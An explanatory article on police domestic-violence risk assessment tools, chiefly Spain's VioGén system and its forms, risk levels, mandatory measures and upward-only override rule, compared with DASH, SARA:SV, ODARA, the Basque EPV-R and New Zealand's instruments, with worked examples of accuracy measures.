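# Police risk assessment tools and how far officers follow their recommendations

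## What are police risk assessment tools, and what does following one mean?

A police risk assessment tool is a fixed set of questions or data fields, with or without a scoring formula, that officers use to rate the chance of future violence. Police use these tools mainly in domestic violence cases, where the same person often attacks the same victim again. The tool produces a risk level, such as low, medium, high or extreme, which usually determines how much protection the victim gets. Officers can often record a different level from the tool's. In Spain, which has run a national system called VioGén since 2007, officers reportedly keep the tool's level 95 percent of the time. *Police Are Looking to Algorithms to Predict Domestic Violence*, an article in The Markup, takes this figure from a report by the Eticas Foundation, a non-profit group that studied the system.

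A risk level is an estimated probability, for a certain period and context, meant to help a professional decide. The *Guía de Procedimiento 2020* (Gabinete de Coordinación y Estudios, 2020), the Spanish interior ministry's manual for officers using VioGén, warns on its cover that an assessment does not predict the future or prove that the reported events took place.

### One report, from interview to court

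Spain, for example, has public and unusually detailed rules. *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025), from Spain's Ministry of the Interior, sets out the procedure that officers have followed since mid-2025. When a woman reports at a police station that her former partner has hit her, the officer looks both of them up in VioGén and opens a case if they do not already share one. The officer then interviews her in a private room, with open questions and, as far as possible, no time limit. The officer should also try to check her account against what the man, witnesses and relatives say, any documents, and whatever police saw at the scene.

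The officer, not the victim, then fills in the tool's standard form about the present and past violence, the suspect, the victim and any children, marking each item yes, no or not known. The system automatically assigns one of four levels. After seeing the level, the officer may raise it if signs that the form does not cover make a higher level necessary to protect the woman, but may not lower it. The officer must complete a first assessment before she leaves the station, but can redo the form for up to 72 hours as information comes in. Only the last version goes into the police file.

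Each level has a set of measures that officers must apply at once. At the low level, the woman gets emergency numbers, advice on protecting herself, and follow-up calls or visits. The medium level adds occasional patrols at random times near her home, workplace and children's school. At the high level, police also frequently check the man's movements and ask the prosecutor for compulsory electronic monitoring. At the extreme level, police give her constant in-person protection until he is no longer an imminent threat.

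Meanwhile, the system sends the judge and the prosecutor a report listing every answer on the form and the resulting risk level. The judge rules on measures that police cannot impose themselves, above all an order that keeps the man away from the woman. After that ruling, and no later than 15 days after the first assessment, officers use a second form to reassess any case graded medium or above. They keep reassessing the case while it is active, within 72 hours if the risk is extreme, seven days if it is high and 30 days if it is medium. Each time, the officer may again raise the resulting level.

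An officer can follow a tool at three separate points: the questions, the risk level and the measures. Following the questions narrows what the officer looks into but leaves a good deal to judgement, because someone still has to decide whether an ambiguous remark counts as a threat. The ministry says that the precision of its forms depends closely on the quality of what officers enter. Following the risk level means recording the one the system proposed. Following the measures means carrying them out. The Spanish rules allow officers to add protection but not to leave out any required measure. If officers cannot authorise or staff the required measures, they must tell their superiors and note it in the system.

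An officer can follow a tool in one sense but not in another. One officer might accept a high risk level but have no patrol to send. Another might answer the questions he is unsure about in whatever way produces the level he already had in mind, and then accept it. Figures on how often officers follow a tool normally cover only whether they accept the level, so they would count both officers as having followed it.

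### Why police adopted them

The most obvious reason to use these tools is that police resources are limited. Spanish police had 101,962 gender violence cases under follow-up in 2024, up 22.3 percent in a year, according to *Incremento en la protección policial a madres víctimas de violencia de género* in El Periódico de Ceuta. No force could guard that many people around the clock, and ranking cases by risk helps police decide whom to prioritize.

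Police also had reason not to leave assessments to each officer's experience and instinct. Two officers can judge the same case differently, and ideas about what a "real" victim looks like can influence their judgement. With a fixed list of questions, every officer considers the same matters, and with a fixed formula, the same answers produce the same risk level at any station in the country. On average, studies have found that formulas perform better than unaided expert judgement.

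That general finding doesn't show that any particular questionnaire works, though. British forces began using a form called DASH (Domestic Abuse, Stalking and Honour Based Violence) in 2009. According to *Predicting Domestic Abuse (Fairly) and Police Risk Assessment* (Turner, Brown and Medina-Ariza, 2022), forces adopted it before anyone had properly evaluated it, and some officers came to see it as red tape.

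European law also pushed police towards assessing risk. Article 22 of the European Union's *Directive 2012/29/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), usually known as the Victims' Rights Directive, obliges member states to give victims a "timely and individual assessment" of their protection needs. The *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council amending Directive 2012/29/EU* (2026) requires appropriately trained people to carry out this assessment, starting as early as possible, for instance at the victim's first contact with the authorities, and to take account of the risks that come from the offender. Member states have 24 months to write the changes into national law, according to *Stricter rules on victims' compensation as EU updates rights law* (2026) in The Brussels Times. Article 51 of the Istanbul Convention, a Council of Europe treaty on violence against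 women, is more specific about the danger, requiring authorities to assess the risk of death, the seriousness of the situation and the risk of repeated violence.

Article 22 does not require a score, and the revised text lets each member state decide how to organise the assessment in practice. "Protection needs" also covers more than the chance of another assault. A standard form is one way to meet the duty, and it is convenient for a ministry that wants to show that every victim received an assessment.

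For *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation*, Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues (2026) brought together 30 British police officers, community representatives and academics to rate possible uses of AI in policing. All four groups that rated the risk profiling of individuals called it unacceptable, and they objected to the idea itself more than to any particular design. Opinion was split on predicting who will become a victim, which three groups rated a medium risk and two rejected. The organisers recruited mainly through networks concerned with racial bias in policing, so the results do not measure police or public opinion. They do suggest that people react differently to grading a suspect than to grading the danger to a victim, even where the underlying data overlap.

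### Who or what sets the level

An actuarial tool uses a fixed formula to combine the answers into a score or a level. The formula can be very simple. An officer using Canada's Ontario Domestic Assault Risk Assessment (ODARA) counts how many of its 13 items are present, and the total corresponds to a risk category that the designers set in advance.

In structured professional judgement, the assessor goes through a set list of risk factors but decides the risk level personally. DASH is a tool of this kind. Turner and colleagues describe it as a form of 27 questions that officers put to the victim before grading the case standard, medium or high. Officers are advised to grade the case high when the victim answers yes to 14 or more questions, but they make the final decision.

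In a machine-learning model, a computer works out from past cases which facts went together with later violence and how heavily to weigh each. An early police example is HART, the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which Jorgensen and colleagues describe as an aid to decisions about police bail in Durham, in northern England. Turner and colleagues built an experimental model for domestic abuse. They took about 60,000 pairs of partners or former partners from one British force's files, with nearly a hundred facts about each case, and had the computer find the combination that best separated the victims who later suffered serious harm from the rest. The model kept 80 of those facts. The most influential was the time since the suspect's last domestic abuse incident, which police can look up without asking the victim anything.

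These categories are not always clear-cut. VioGén applies a fixed formula and does not learn from new cases, but officers may raise its result. Spain's Ministry of the Interior calls this "semi-actuarial" and reserves "actuarial" for tools whose output professionals cannot change, while researchers often use "actuarial" for both. An officer can accept or reject a tool's risk level only if the tool proposes one. With structured professional judgement, the only level may be the one the officer chose, so there may be no recommendation to follow.

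### Measuring accuracy

Whether it is wise to follow a tool depends partly on how often it is right, and "right" can mean several things. In a hypothetical set of 100 cases, a tool grades each one high or low risk, and researchers then check which victims suffered further violence within a year.

| | Further violence | No further violence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded high | 7 | 18 | 25 |
| Graded low | 3 | 72 | 75 |
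| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of all assessed cases in which the predicted event happens, here 10 out of 100, or 10 percent. Sensitivity is the share of violent cases that the tool graded high, 7 out of 10, or 70 percent. Specificity is the share of non-violent cases that it graded low, 72 out of 90, or 80 percent. The three cases in the bottom left are false negatives, in which the tool gave a low grade and violence followed. The 18 cases above and to the right of them are false positives.

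Turner and colleagues point out that a false positive puts an unnecessary burden on services already short of resources, while a false negative can leave a victim without support that might have prevented serious harm. Overall accuracy does not reflect this difference. The invented tool is correct in 79 cases out of 100, while a rule that graded everyone low would be correct in 90 but miss every victim who needed help.

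Of the 25 cases that the tool graded high, only 7, or 28 percent, turned violent. Researchers call this share the positive predictive value, and it falls quickly as the event gets rarer. Among the intimate partner cases that Turner and colleagues studied, 22.5 percent of victims had a new domestic abuse incident recorded within a year, but only 3.6 percent suffered serious harm by the researchers' definition. If the invented tool were used on 1,000 cases with a base rate of 3.6 percent, and its sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, it would grade about 218 cases high. About 25 of those, or roughly one in nine, would turn violent. An officer may therefore be right to think that most high grades are false alarms, but the tool may still be useful.

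The most common summary figure in this field is the AUC ("area under the curve"). It is the probability that a randomly chosen case with repeat violence scored higher than a randomly chosen case without. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The table gives 10 times 90, or 900, such pairs. The violent case has the higher grade in 504 of them (7 times 72). The two grades are equal in 342, and each of these pairs counts as half. That makes 675 out of 900, an AUC of 0.75. Turner and colleagues report that values of about 0.67 to 0.73 are considered good in the domestic abuse literature.

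An AUC measures how well a tool ranks cases, but the threshold between low and high risk has to be chosen separately. With a lower threshold for "high", the tool flags more of the violent cases, but police also send more patrols to homes where nothing would have happened.

### Agreement and judgement

An override is an officer's decision to record a different level from the one the tool proposed. The agreement rate is the share of cases in which the recorded level matches the tool's. Some authors call it the concordance rate or the adherence rate, though "adherence" suggests that officers meant to follow the tool, which the rate cannot show. If officers kept the proposed level in 95 of the 100 invented cases, the agreement rate would be 95 percent, whether the five overrides corrected all three false negatives or none of them.

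An officer who agrees with a tool may have reached that view through independent judgement or deference. Independent judgement means the officer formed a view of the risk from the evidence and would have held it without seeing the tool's output. Deference means accepting the output because the tool gave it, whatever the officer would otherwise have concluded. This can be reasonable, since an officer with little experience of domestic violence may do better by trusting a well-tested formula than a hunch. Automation bias is a faulty form of deference, in which people tend to follow an automated output despite available evidence that it is wrong. It also includes relying on the absence of a warning, as when an officer looks no further into a worrying story because no warning has appeared on the screen.

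Suppose a risk assessment tool rates three similar cases as medium, each handled by a different officer. The first officer had listened to the victim and decided on medium before seeing the rating. The second had no view and would have accepted any rating. The third thought the danger was high, but doubted herself when she saw the rating and let it stand. All three files show a medium level and no override.

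Officially, all three officers made their own decisions. Spain's Ministry of the Interior states that the officer supervises and makes the final decision on the risk, whether or not they agree with the system, based on the available information and their own knowledge and experience. That describes the first officer well, the second hardly at all, and the third only formally. When an officer agrees with the tool, it may therefore be unclear whether the officer made a judgment.

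## How does Spain's VioGén system turn police answers into a risk level?

VioGén is a web application in which Spanish police open gender violence cases, grade the risk and record the protection they give. The interior ministry launched it in July 2007, under a 2004 law on men's violence against their partners and former partners. According to the ministry's book on the system, *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja* (González Álvarez, López Ossorio and Muñoz Rivas, 2018), Spain's two national forces, the National Police and the Civil Guard, must use it, while regional and local forces may join. Courts, prosecutors, prisons, forensic institutes and social services also have access.

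By January 2025 police had carried out more than 7,115,000 risk assessments for over 831,500 women, according to Spain's Ministry of the Interior, up from more than three million assessments in 2018. Most were repeats, since each woman had between eight and nine on average. Europa Press' *Interior sitúa en 106.992 los casos activos por violencia de género* (2026) reports 106,992 active cases in autumn 2026. Just under 1% of these (1,046) were at the high or extreme level.

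The current model consists of the software, rebuilt as VioGén 2, and the protocol, the rules that officers follow when they use it (Ministerio de Política Territorial y Memoria Democrática, 2025). The interior ministry issued the protocol as an annex to Instruction 1/2025, which took effect on 30 June 2025 and replaced six instructions from 2019 to 2024.

### Filling in the first form

Officers use two forms. They complete the first, the VPR (*Valoración Policial del Riesgo*, or police risk assessment), after a first report, a new complaint about the same man, or a breach of a court order. They must also complete it if they learn of the violence another way and the woman does not file a complaint.

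The VPR 4.0 form, described by González Álvarez and colleagues, had 39 indicators in four dimensions. Under the current protocol, officers are to gather information on present and past violence, the suspect, the victim, any children in her care and other aggravating circumstances. Its indicators include plans or threats to harm the woman, extreme jealousy or suspicions of infidelity, the man's violent record or addictions, and the woman's stated wish to end the relationship.

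The officer, rather than the victim, answers these indicators, so a "yes" on the form records the officer's finding and may differ from what the woman said. Spain's Ministry of the Interior warns that women reporting violence are often in shock or confused. Some justify the man's behaviour, play down the harm or blame themselves. Others know that he is dangerous but believe they can manage him, which the ministry calls an "illusion of control".

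The risk level depends partly on how officers conduct the interview. The protocol advises them to start with neutral topics, let the woman talk without interruption, respect her silences and ask about gaps only afterwards. At the end, they summarise her account with her to clear up inconsistencies. An officer who rushes through the indicators as yes-or-no questions may complete the form but collect worse data.

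Officers may answer "not known", but the ministry wants them to do so as rarely as possible. They have 72 hours to redo the form, which gives them time to replace a "not known" with a yes or a no, for example by checking criminal records or talking to a neighbour. The ministry also says that the quality of the first assessment largely shapes the later ones.

### From answers to a level

The computer gives the answers different weights, combines them into a score and uses fixed cut-offs to convert the score into a risk level.

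Instruction 1/2025 names the levels and some of the indicators but gives no weights or cut-offs, so a judge or prosecutor reading a case report can't work out how the answers led to the level, or how close the case came to the next level. Secrecy has a practical advantage, because an officer who doesn't know the weights will find it harder to steer the form towards a chosen level. But it also makes it harder for a victim's or suspect's lawyer to notice when a single doubtful answer decided the result.

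The indicators in the following illustrative case resemble those in the protocol, but the weights and cut-offs are invented. A total of 0 to 4 points is low risk, 5 to 8 medium, 9 to 12 high, and 13 or more extreme. An answer of "not known" adds no points.

| Indicator | Invented weight | Answer at the station | Answer two days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans or threats to harm her | 3 | Yes | Yes |
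| Extreme jealousy | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| She has said she wants to leave him | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| His violent record or addictions | 2 | Not known | Yes |
| Attempted strangulation | 4 | Not known | No |
| **Total** | | **7** | **9** |
| **Level** | | **Medium** | **High** |

At the station, the woman's case scores 7 points, a medium risk. Two days later, the officer has found an old assault conviction, and the woman has said that the man never grabbed her by the neck. The new total is 9, a high risk, because the officer knows more about the man, not because he has become more dangerous. If he had tried to strangle her, the total would have been 13, an extreme risk.

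In the illustration, a woman with 9 points gets much more protection than a woman with 8, though their situations are nearly the same, because the cut-off falls between them. A "not known" answer adds no points, so an officer who asks few questions will tend to produce low risk levels. Instruction 1/2025 doesn't set out how the real formula treats "not known" answers, but the ministry's insistence on reducing them suggests that they make the result less reliable.

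### A separate calculation for lethal violence

A formula that predicts another assault may be poor at picking out the few men who will kill, because killings are rare even among reported cases. Partners or former partners had killed at least 50 women in Spain in 2026 by the start of December, according to *Maslaska defiende que la violencia machista es una "realidad"* (2026), a report by the public broadcaster RTVE. Even if all of them had been active VioGén cases, that would be fewer than one in 2,000 active cases.

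In their 2018 book, González Álvarez and colleagues described plans for a "dual" assessment that would pair a revised first form with a homicide scale. The combined version is VPR 5.0-H. The officer still fills in one form, but the system uses the answers to grade the chance of further violence and, in a separate calculation, to check for a pattern associated with killings.

The current protocol keeps this second purpose. When a specific combination of indicators appears, the system marks the file as a "case of special relevance", meaning a significantly higher chance of very serious or lethal violence. It also generates a notice for the judge and the prosecutor, recommending further assessment by the courts and other urgent measures. Spain's Ministry of the Interior does not list the combination in the instruction.

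The alert is separate from the risk level, so a medium-risk case can still carry a warning that the woman's life may be in danger. For such a case, police must ask the prosecutor for electronic monitoring of the man, which they otherwise do only at the high and extreme levels. At the medium and high levels, they must also wait at least seven days before the first reassessment. The ministry wants to keep the level from dropping sharply during a critical period. The delay also gives the judge time to order a forensic assessment and the police time to learn its result. At the extreme level, officers may reassess sooner, once they have brought the danger under control, for instance by arresting the man.

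The file keeps a record of the alert even if a later assessment no longer triggers it. An officer who sees a case fall from high to low risk can therefore find out that it was once flagged as potentially lethal.

The software produces two other automatic notices. One alerts the judge that the woman's children may be at risk of direct violence and recommends a forensic assessment of them. The other concerns "persistent aggressors", men whom other women have already reported. Police may tell the woman that the man's data already appear in VioGén only if the case is rated high or extreme risk, or medium with the special relevance alert. The officer must also have marked all four of the indicators mentioned above: threats or plans, jealousy, a violent record or addictions, and the woman's wish to leave. The reported violence must be serious, and the man's record must include violent or dangerous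 conduct reported by an earlier victim in the previous five years. If these conditions are met, a specialist officer decides in each case whether the disclosure is necessary and proportionate.

### Four levels instead of five

Until 2025 VioGén had a fifth level, "not appreciated" (*no apreciado*), below low. In concept, it meant the same risk as in the general population, with no specific factor raising it, rather than no risk at all. The Ministry of the Interior abolished the level in Instruction 1/2025 because the name did not fit the fact that some women in this group were attacked again, including in potentially serious ways.

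The reform changed both the label and the point of comparison. The ministry now defines low risk as the risk expected for an average woman within a population of victims, taking some additional risk factors into account. A woman rated low risk is therefore at low risk compared with other women who have reported violence, but may still be in more danger than most people.

The new name avoids telling a woman who has just reported an assault that police see no risk, but it does not itself improve the prediction. The formula can still place a woman who is about to suffer a serious attack in the lowest group. The protection given to that group could help her, because even the lowest level now includes contact with police and safety advice.

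The table gives more examples of the compulsory measures, with the deadline for routine reassessment. Each level also includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | For the woman | For the man | Reassess within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 24-hour police contact number; referral to victim support; online safety advice | Request to hand over guns and licence voluntarily | 60 days if court measures are in force, 90 if not |
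| Medium | Personal interview; transfer to a shelter if appropriate; escort to court or other appointments that may be risky | Regular checks that he obeys court measures | 30 days |
| High | Advice to change her phone number and delete social media profiles; discussion of moving if police have not found him | Occasional interviews; frequent random checks on his movements | 7 days |
| Extreme | Permanent in-person protection; police at her children's school at arrival and leaving times | Intensive control of his movements | 72 hours |

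At the upper levels, much of the added protection depends on the woman, who may have to leave her home or give up her phone number and online accounts. At the extreme level, police advise her to create a new digital identity. Officers must tell her the risk level, the main indicators behind it and the specific dangers she faces, and record that they have done so. They also draw up a personal safety plan with her and remove any advice that does not fit her circumstances.

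When a woman makes this work difficult or refuses protection, the ministry tells officers to look for reasons such as fear, emotional ties or economic dependence before treating the refusal as final. If she repeatedly and explicitly gives up protection, police may close the case, but only if the risk level is low or medium and no court measures are in force. They must then inform the judge and prosecutor and record what they did to keep protecting her.

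### How a level changes over time

Officers use the second form, the VPER (*Valoración Policial de la Evolución del Riesgo*), to follow a case in which no new violence has come to light. They complete it at routine deadlines, when a judge or prosecutor asks for it, and when they learn something new about the woman, the man or their situation that could affect the risk. If there is a new attack, they go back to the first form.

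González Álvarez and colleagues describe the first form as the more sensitive and the second as the more specific. Sensitivity matters most at the start, when officers know little and a missed case could be fatal. Greater specificity later lets police move patrols to other women. The design depends on officers learning more between the two forms. If officers merely repeat their old answers on the second form after a quiet month, the lower risk level may reflect the passing of time more than new knowledge.

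Police send the judge and prosecutor the result of the first form in each case, but they report a reassessment only if the risk level has risen. A judge told in March that a case was high risk will not routinely hear from the police that it had fallen to medium by May. The rule spares courts reports about improving cases, but it can leave them with an outdated view of the risk.

The level also influences when police stop following a case. They may generally make it inactive only if the level is low, no court measures are in force, and they have had contact with the woman at least once and reassessed the case. The officer must also judge that the conditions for a new attack are absent. Police may make a case inactive at any level in some situations, such as when the man is in prison and can't approach her, when either of them dies, or when police have been unable to find her for three months.

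Since the reform, some cases go through an intermediate stage, called supervision, before they become inactive. Police supervise a case for at least three months if its risk level was medium or higher at any time in the previous three months, if it carried an alert for lethal violence or for children in the past year, or if the woman filed at least two further complaints within six months of the first. They can extend the period, and must return to full follow-up if she files a new complaint. Ordinarily, they can close the case only when the risk level is low and, where possible, after interviewing the woman. Published totals vary depending on whether they include supervised cases. *En España hay 111.166 casos activos y supervisados de víctimas de violencia* (Baena, 2026), from the news agency EFE, includes them and so gives a higher figure than the count of active cases.

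### When an officer may change the level

After the first form, an officer who has seen the automatic level may raise it but not lower it, and only because of signs that the form does not reflect. For reassessments, Spain's Ministry of the Interior words these grounds a little more broadly, to include "professional observations" that the indicators do not cover. Officers should also weigh information that other institutions, such as social services or prisons, have entered in VioGén.

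Spain's Ministry of the Interior words the grounds a little more broadly for reassessments. They include "professional observations" that the indicators do not cover. Officers should also weigh information that other institutions, such as social services or prisons, have entered in VioGén.

In the illustration above, suppose the officer learns that the woman's brother, who has been staying with her, will move out on Friday. The form has no question about this, so the officer may raise the level from medium to high. If the officer has no new information but thinks that the man's threats deserve more than 3 points, then on a strict reading there is no ground for an override, because the formula already includes the threats and the rule only lets officers add facts that the formula lacks.

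In practice the line is hard to enforce. Almost every case has some feature that no form covers, and an officer who is worried about a woman can usually point to one. Her tone of voice when describing a threat could count as a separate sign or as part of the threat. An officer who takes the rule literally will override less often than one who treats it as permission to follow a hunch.

An officer who considers the level too high cannot lower it. If an answer was wrong, the officer can correct it while the first form is still open, and the level may fall. Otherwise the officer has to wait for a reassessment. This rule prevents an optimistic officer from reducing a woman's protection below the level the formula produces. It also means that officers must provide all the measures for cases they believe are rated too high, using staff they would rather send elsewhere.

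The rule also affects the agreement rate, because officers who think the level is too high have to leave it unchanged and are counted as agreeing with the tool. The instruction does not require officers to record their own estimate before they see the automatic level.

It is less clear how long officers have been unable to lower a level. The ministry issued its first protocol as Instruction 10/2007, revised it in October 2007, 2008 and 2016, and replaced it with Instruction 4/2019. González Álvarez and colleagues wrote, while the 2016 rules applied, that officers assign whichever level they think fit, which would include a lower one. That wording may be loose. In Instruction 1/2025, the ministry itself first states that officers can "modify" the result, and specifies only several pages later that they can modify it upwards.

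Instruction 1/2025 gives no date for the restriction, but it appears to be older than 2025. The ministry's stated aim was mainly to merge existing rules into one text, and the instruction announces and explains the end of the "not appreciated" level but does not present the upward-only rule as a change. This evidence is indirect and does not show whether the restriction dates from 2019, 2016 or the first protocol. The date affects how to interpret older override figures. Rare overrides mean that officers rarely objected in either direction only if they could lower levels at the time; otherwise, the figures do not show how often officers found the level too high.

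### The protocol announced in December 2026

On 1 December 2026 Fernando Grande-Marlaska, the caretaker interior minister, announced a new police assessment for VioGén 2. RTVE reported that it will include indicators such as digital harassment and economic control. Two days later Borraz (2026) wrote in the elDiario.es article *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén* that the ministry was still preparing the protocol and that the next government would have to implement it. The new factors come from an analysis of dozens of killings and attempted killings.

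The protocol is a plan that a future government could change, delay or drop, and Instruction 1/2025 remains in force. The current rules already provide a way to collect evidence on killings and attempted killings, because the specialist police unit adds a report on each case to VioGén as soon as possible. But a study of killings alone can't show which factors distinguish them from other cases. Digital harassment, for example, may appear in most killings but also in thousands of cases in which nobody dies, so the designers need to compare the two groups before they give it a weight.

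The 2025 protocol already requires officers to pay special attention to threats, coercion and harassment by electronic means, and to include a risk assessment when they find them. If the form does not capture this digital abuse, an officer can cite it as a reason to raise the risk level. Once it has its own indicator, the formula counts it automatically in every case, and the officer can no longer rely on it alone to justify an override.

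## How do other police tools set a risk level, and how much do they leave to the officer?

In VioGén, the software recommends a risk level, which the officer may raise but not lower. With DASH in England and Wales and SARA:SV in Norway, the assessor chooses the level after going through a list of questions or risk factors. In Ontario and the Basque Country, the answers add up to a score, which determines the level. Police in Durham and the Netherlands have stopped using tools that graded people from police records, without a victim interview.

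### Levels that a person chooses

At a domestic abuse call, the victim answers the DASH questions, and the officer then compares the case with written definitions of three risk levels. According to Turner and colleagues, "high" means the officer believes the victim is at risk of serious harm, which could happen at any time. "Medium" means serious harm is unlikely unless the victim's or the suspect's circumstances change, and "standard" means nothing indicates that serious harm is likely. Officers refer high-risk victims to a multi-agency risk assessment conference, where several services agree on a plan to protect the victim and manage the abuser.

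No formula links the answers to the definitions, so the officer has to decide how to weigh a threat with a knife against several reassuring answers. The only set threshold is the advice to grade a case high at 14 or more yes answers, and an officer who grades such a case medium is departing from a recommendation. Below 14 there is no recommendation, so a victim with four very alarming answers depends entirely on the officer to notice how serious they are. Her case could be graded too low if officers came to treat 14 as the minimum for a high grade, which the advice does not say.

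In 2014 the police inspectorate asked the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, to review DASH. The College's replacement is the Domestic Abuse Risk Assessment (DARA). Turner and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the new form was still being piloted and was meant to have fewer, better-worded questions. The College designed DARA for the first officers to arrive, with more emphasis on controlling behaviour and how often it happens. Officers using it collect different evidence but still choose the grade themselves. Forces have switched at different times, and DASH has remained in use alongside DARA.

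Norwegian police have used SARA:SV, which Swedish police know as B-SAFER, since 2015. It is a short version of the Spousal Assault Risk Assessment, a Canadian guide written for psychologists. Five of its 15 risk factors concern the suspect's past violence towards partners, five his current mental and social situation, and five the victim's vulnerability. The assessor codes each factor 0 if absent, 1 if possible or partly present, and 2 if present, and can add other relevant information in a separate field.

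The assessor weighs the coded factors and decides on low, medium or high, with no cut-off scores, so one case with three factors present might be high and another with six might be medium. This lets the assessor respond to an unusual case, but it also gives two assessors room to disagree. Norwegian officers have reported that they do not know how to weigh the factors or where low ends and medium begins. In one comparison of two seemingly similar cases, different assessors graded one low and the other high.

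Norway responded by taking risk assessment away from ordinary officers. Since December 2022, a "preventive risk analyst" who has taken a compulsory course has had to make the assessment and, in cases the analyst follows up, repeat it at least every three months. The analyst can check criminal records, the firearms register and the investigation file, but often works far from the victim and relies on what other officers have collected. Patrol officers receive the risk level from the analyst and can defer to the analyst's judgment, much as Spanish officers can defer to a computer's rating.

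The arrangement also depends on having enough analysts, because it relies entirely on expert judgement. In Oslo, the share of partner violence cases with an assessment reportedly fell from almost 100 percent in 2023 to 30 percent in 2024 because posts were vacant. Simple scoring forms avoid this problem, since any officer with basic training can complete them.

### Levels that come from a sum

Ontario's ODARA uses a simple formula that adds one point for each item that applies, out of 13. A threat to kill during the current assault is one item, and the couple having more than one child between them is another.

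An officer using ODARA cannot add points for a concern that is not among its 13 items. If the man being assessed has just lost his job and blames his wife for it, the officer can mention this when asking for protective measures, but the score stays the same. The officer has discretion in answering the items and in deciding what to do after scoring.

The Basque police, the Ertzaintza, have used a longer scored form, the EPV (*Escala de Predicción del Riesgo de Violencia Grave contra la pareja*), since 2007. Its designers compared 269 men reported for severe violence, such as attempted killings or attacks with weapons, with 812 reported for less serious violence. They kept the 20 of 58 interview questions that best separated the two groups. Echeburúa, Amor and colleagues then gave the questions different weights in *Escala de Predicción del Riesgo de Violencia Grave contra la pareja* (2010),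 which produced the current version, the EPV-R.

| Points if present | Items |
|---|---|
| 3 | More frequent and more serious incidents in the past month; serious or death threats in the past month; threats with weapons or dangerous objects; clear intention to cause serious injury; very intense jealousy or controlling behaviour; violence towards people other than partners; alcohol or drug abuse; cruelty, contempt and lack of remorse; excuses for the violence; victim's belief in the past month that her life is in danger; victim's attempts to withdraw complaints or go back on leaving or reporting him |
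| 2 | Recent harassment or breach of a restraining order; physical violence that could cause injury; violence in front of children or relatives; sexual assault in the relationship; violence towards an earlier partner; victim's illness, isolation or dependence |
| 1 | Foreign origin of the man or the woman; recent or ongoing separation; mental illness with abandoned treatment |

The maximum score is 48 points. Unlike the makers of VioGén, Echeburúa and colleagues published every weight, so a lawyer can check the sum by hand.

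The way the researchers chose the weights is less reassuring. They weighted each item by how strongly it correlated with the rest of the form, not by how well it predicted a later attack. An item that correlated strongly, because it tended to appear with the other danger signs, received three points. A warning sign that often occurs alone would get a low weight, however dangerous it was. Separation had almost no correlation with the other items and counts for one point, although the woman's wish to leave is among VioGén's indicators. Foreign origin had a correlation of zero. Echeburúa and colleagues kept both items because they considered the 20 questions psychologically coherent as a set.

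The officer also has to interpret the items. AlgorithmWatch's *Basque Country* reports that, according to Oskar Fernandez, a chief inspector in the Ertzaintza, "foreign" means coming from a non-Western culture, so a French person would not count. Officers do not appear to have a list of countries to follow. In the published form, jealousy scores either zero or three points, so an officer who thinks a man is quite jealous but not "very intensely" so has to choose between the two.

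Echeburúa and colleagues tested how much the score depends on who fills in the form by having two officers independently complete the original, unweighted version for the same 72 cases. Their total scores had a correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean the scores rose and fell together perfectly. The formula was identical for both officers, so any difference in the totals came from their answers, which means an officer can considerably affect the result without overriding it.

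Missing answers are common. To build EPV-R, the revised version, Echeburúa and colleagues had to discard 1,412 incomplete forms and were left with 450. They count a form as valid only if the officer answers at least 12 items, including at least six of the 11 that carry three points. Conversion tables then estimate the rest.

Suppose an officer leaves five of the three-point items blank and marks four of the other six as present. If the officer answers no to all nine items that are not worth three points, the raw total is 12. The table for the three-point items raises it to 21, on the assumption that the five blanks would have followed roughly the same pattern as the answers. If the officer had answered no to those five, the total would have stayed at 12. On the current scale, 21 is a high risk and 12 a moderate one, and the judge who receives the result may not know that it rests partly on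 an estimate.

The bands have changed as well. Echeburúa and colleagues proposed low risk up to 9 points, moderate from 10 to 23, and high from 24. By 2019 the Basque police had four levels, according to *Escala de predicción de riesgo en la mujer (EPV-R)* (Eguimendia Sagredo, 2019). These were "basic" up to 9 points, moderate from 10 to 17, high from 18 to 23, and "special" from 24. The woman in the example would have been at moderate risk under the original bands. The same answers, with the same weights, can therefore lead to a different label and different protection.

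As in VioGén, Basque officers may raise the risk level but never lower it. Fernandez told AlgorithmWatch, "We normally increase the grading on the risk offered by EPV-R." That could mean that officers raise most levels, or only that any change they make is an increase. Eguimendia Sagredo's figures fit the second reading better, since 3,398 of the 4,642 women with open gender violence cases in May 2019, or 73 percent, were at the lowest level. The Ertzaintza does not count the changes, so its records cannot show which reading is correct.

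Judges receive the EPV-R result in every case, along with the complaint and any medical evidence. Julián García, an examining judge in the Basque Country for 14 years, told AlgorithmWatch that the result came with little explanation of how police had reached it. In one case, a man watched a woman from a bench outside her home and rang her bell at night, waking her and her daughter. EPV-R rated the risk as low, but García considered it high and granted a protection order. Persistent stalking adds two points under "recent harassment", while most of the items worth more points concern threats, violence or the man's attitude. García could correct the result because he looked at the facts himself. A judge with an hour to decide and only the victim's statement might find it harder to disregard a low rating.

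### Two instruments in New Zealand

New Zealand Police use two instruments together to guide frontline officers' response to family violence. The Static Assessment of Family Violence Recidivism (SAFVR) covers facts that do not change between visits, such as past offences. The Dynamic Risk Assessment (DYRA) covers circumstances that can change and has its own scoring rules. In principle, officers get a long-term picture of the person as well as a picture of the current danger.

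Combining DYRA with SAFVR has not worked as intended. As part of a project to redesign the instruments, Jolliffe Simpson, a lecturer at the University of Waikato, examined 18,348 assessments made between July 2023 and June 2024. Adding the three best DYRA items to SAFVR improved its predictions so little that officers would be unlikely to notice any benefit. Officers also may not have been using DYRA as its designers intended, so it is hard to tell how far the questions themselves explain the poor results. In a 2026 seminar summary, Jolliffe Simpson recommends revising DYRA's items and scoring. New Zealand Police have begun to act on the recommendations and plan further evaluation and changes over three to four years.

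### Levels that come from police records

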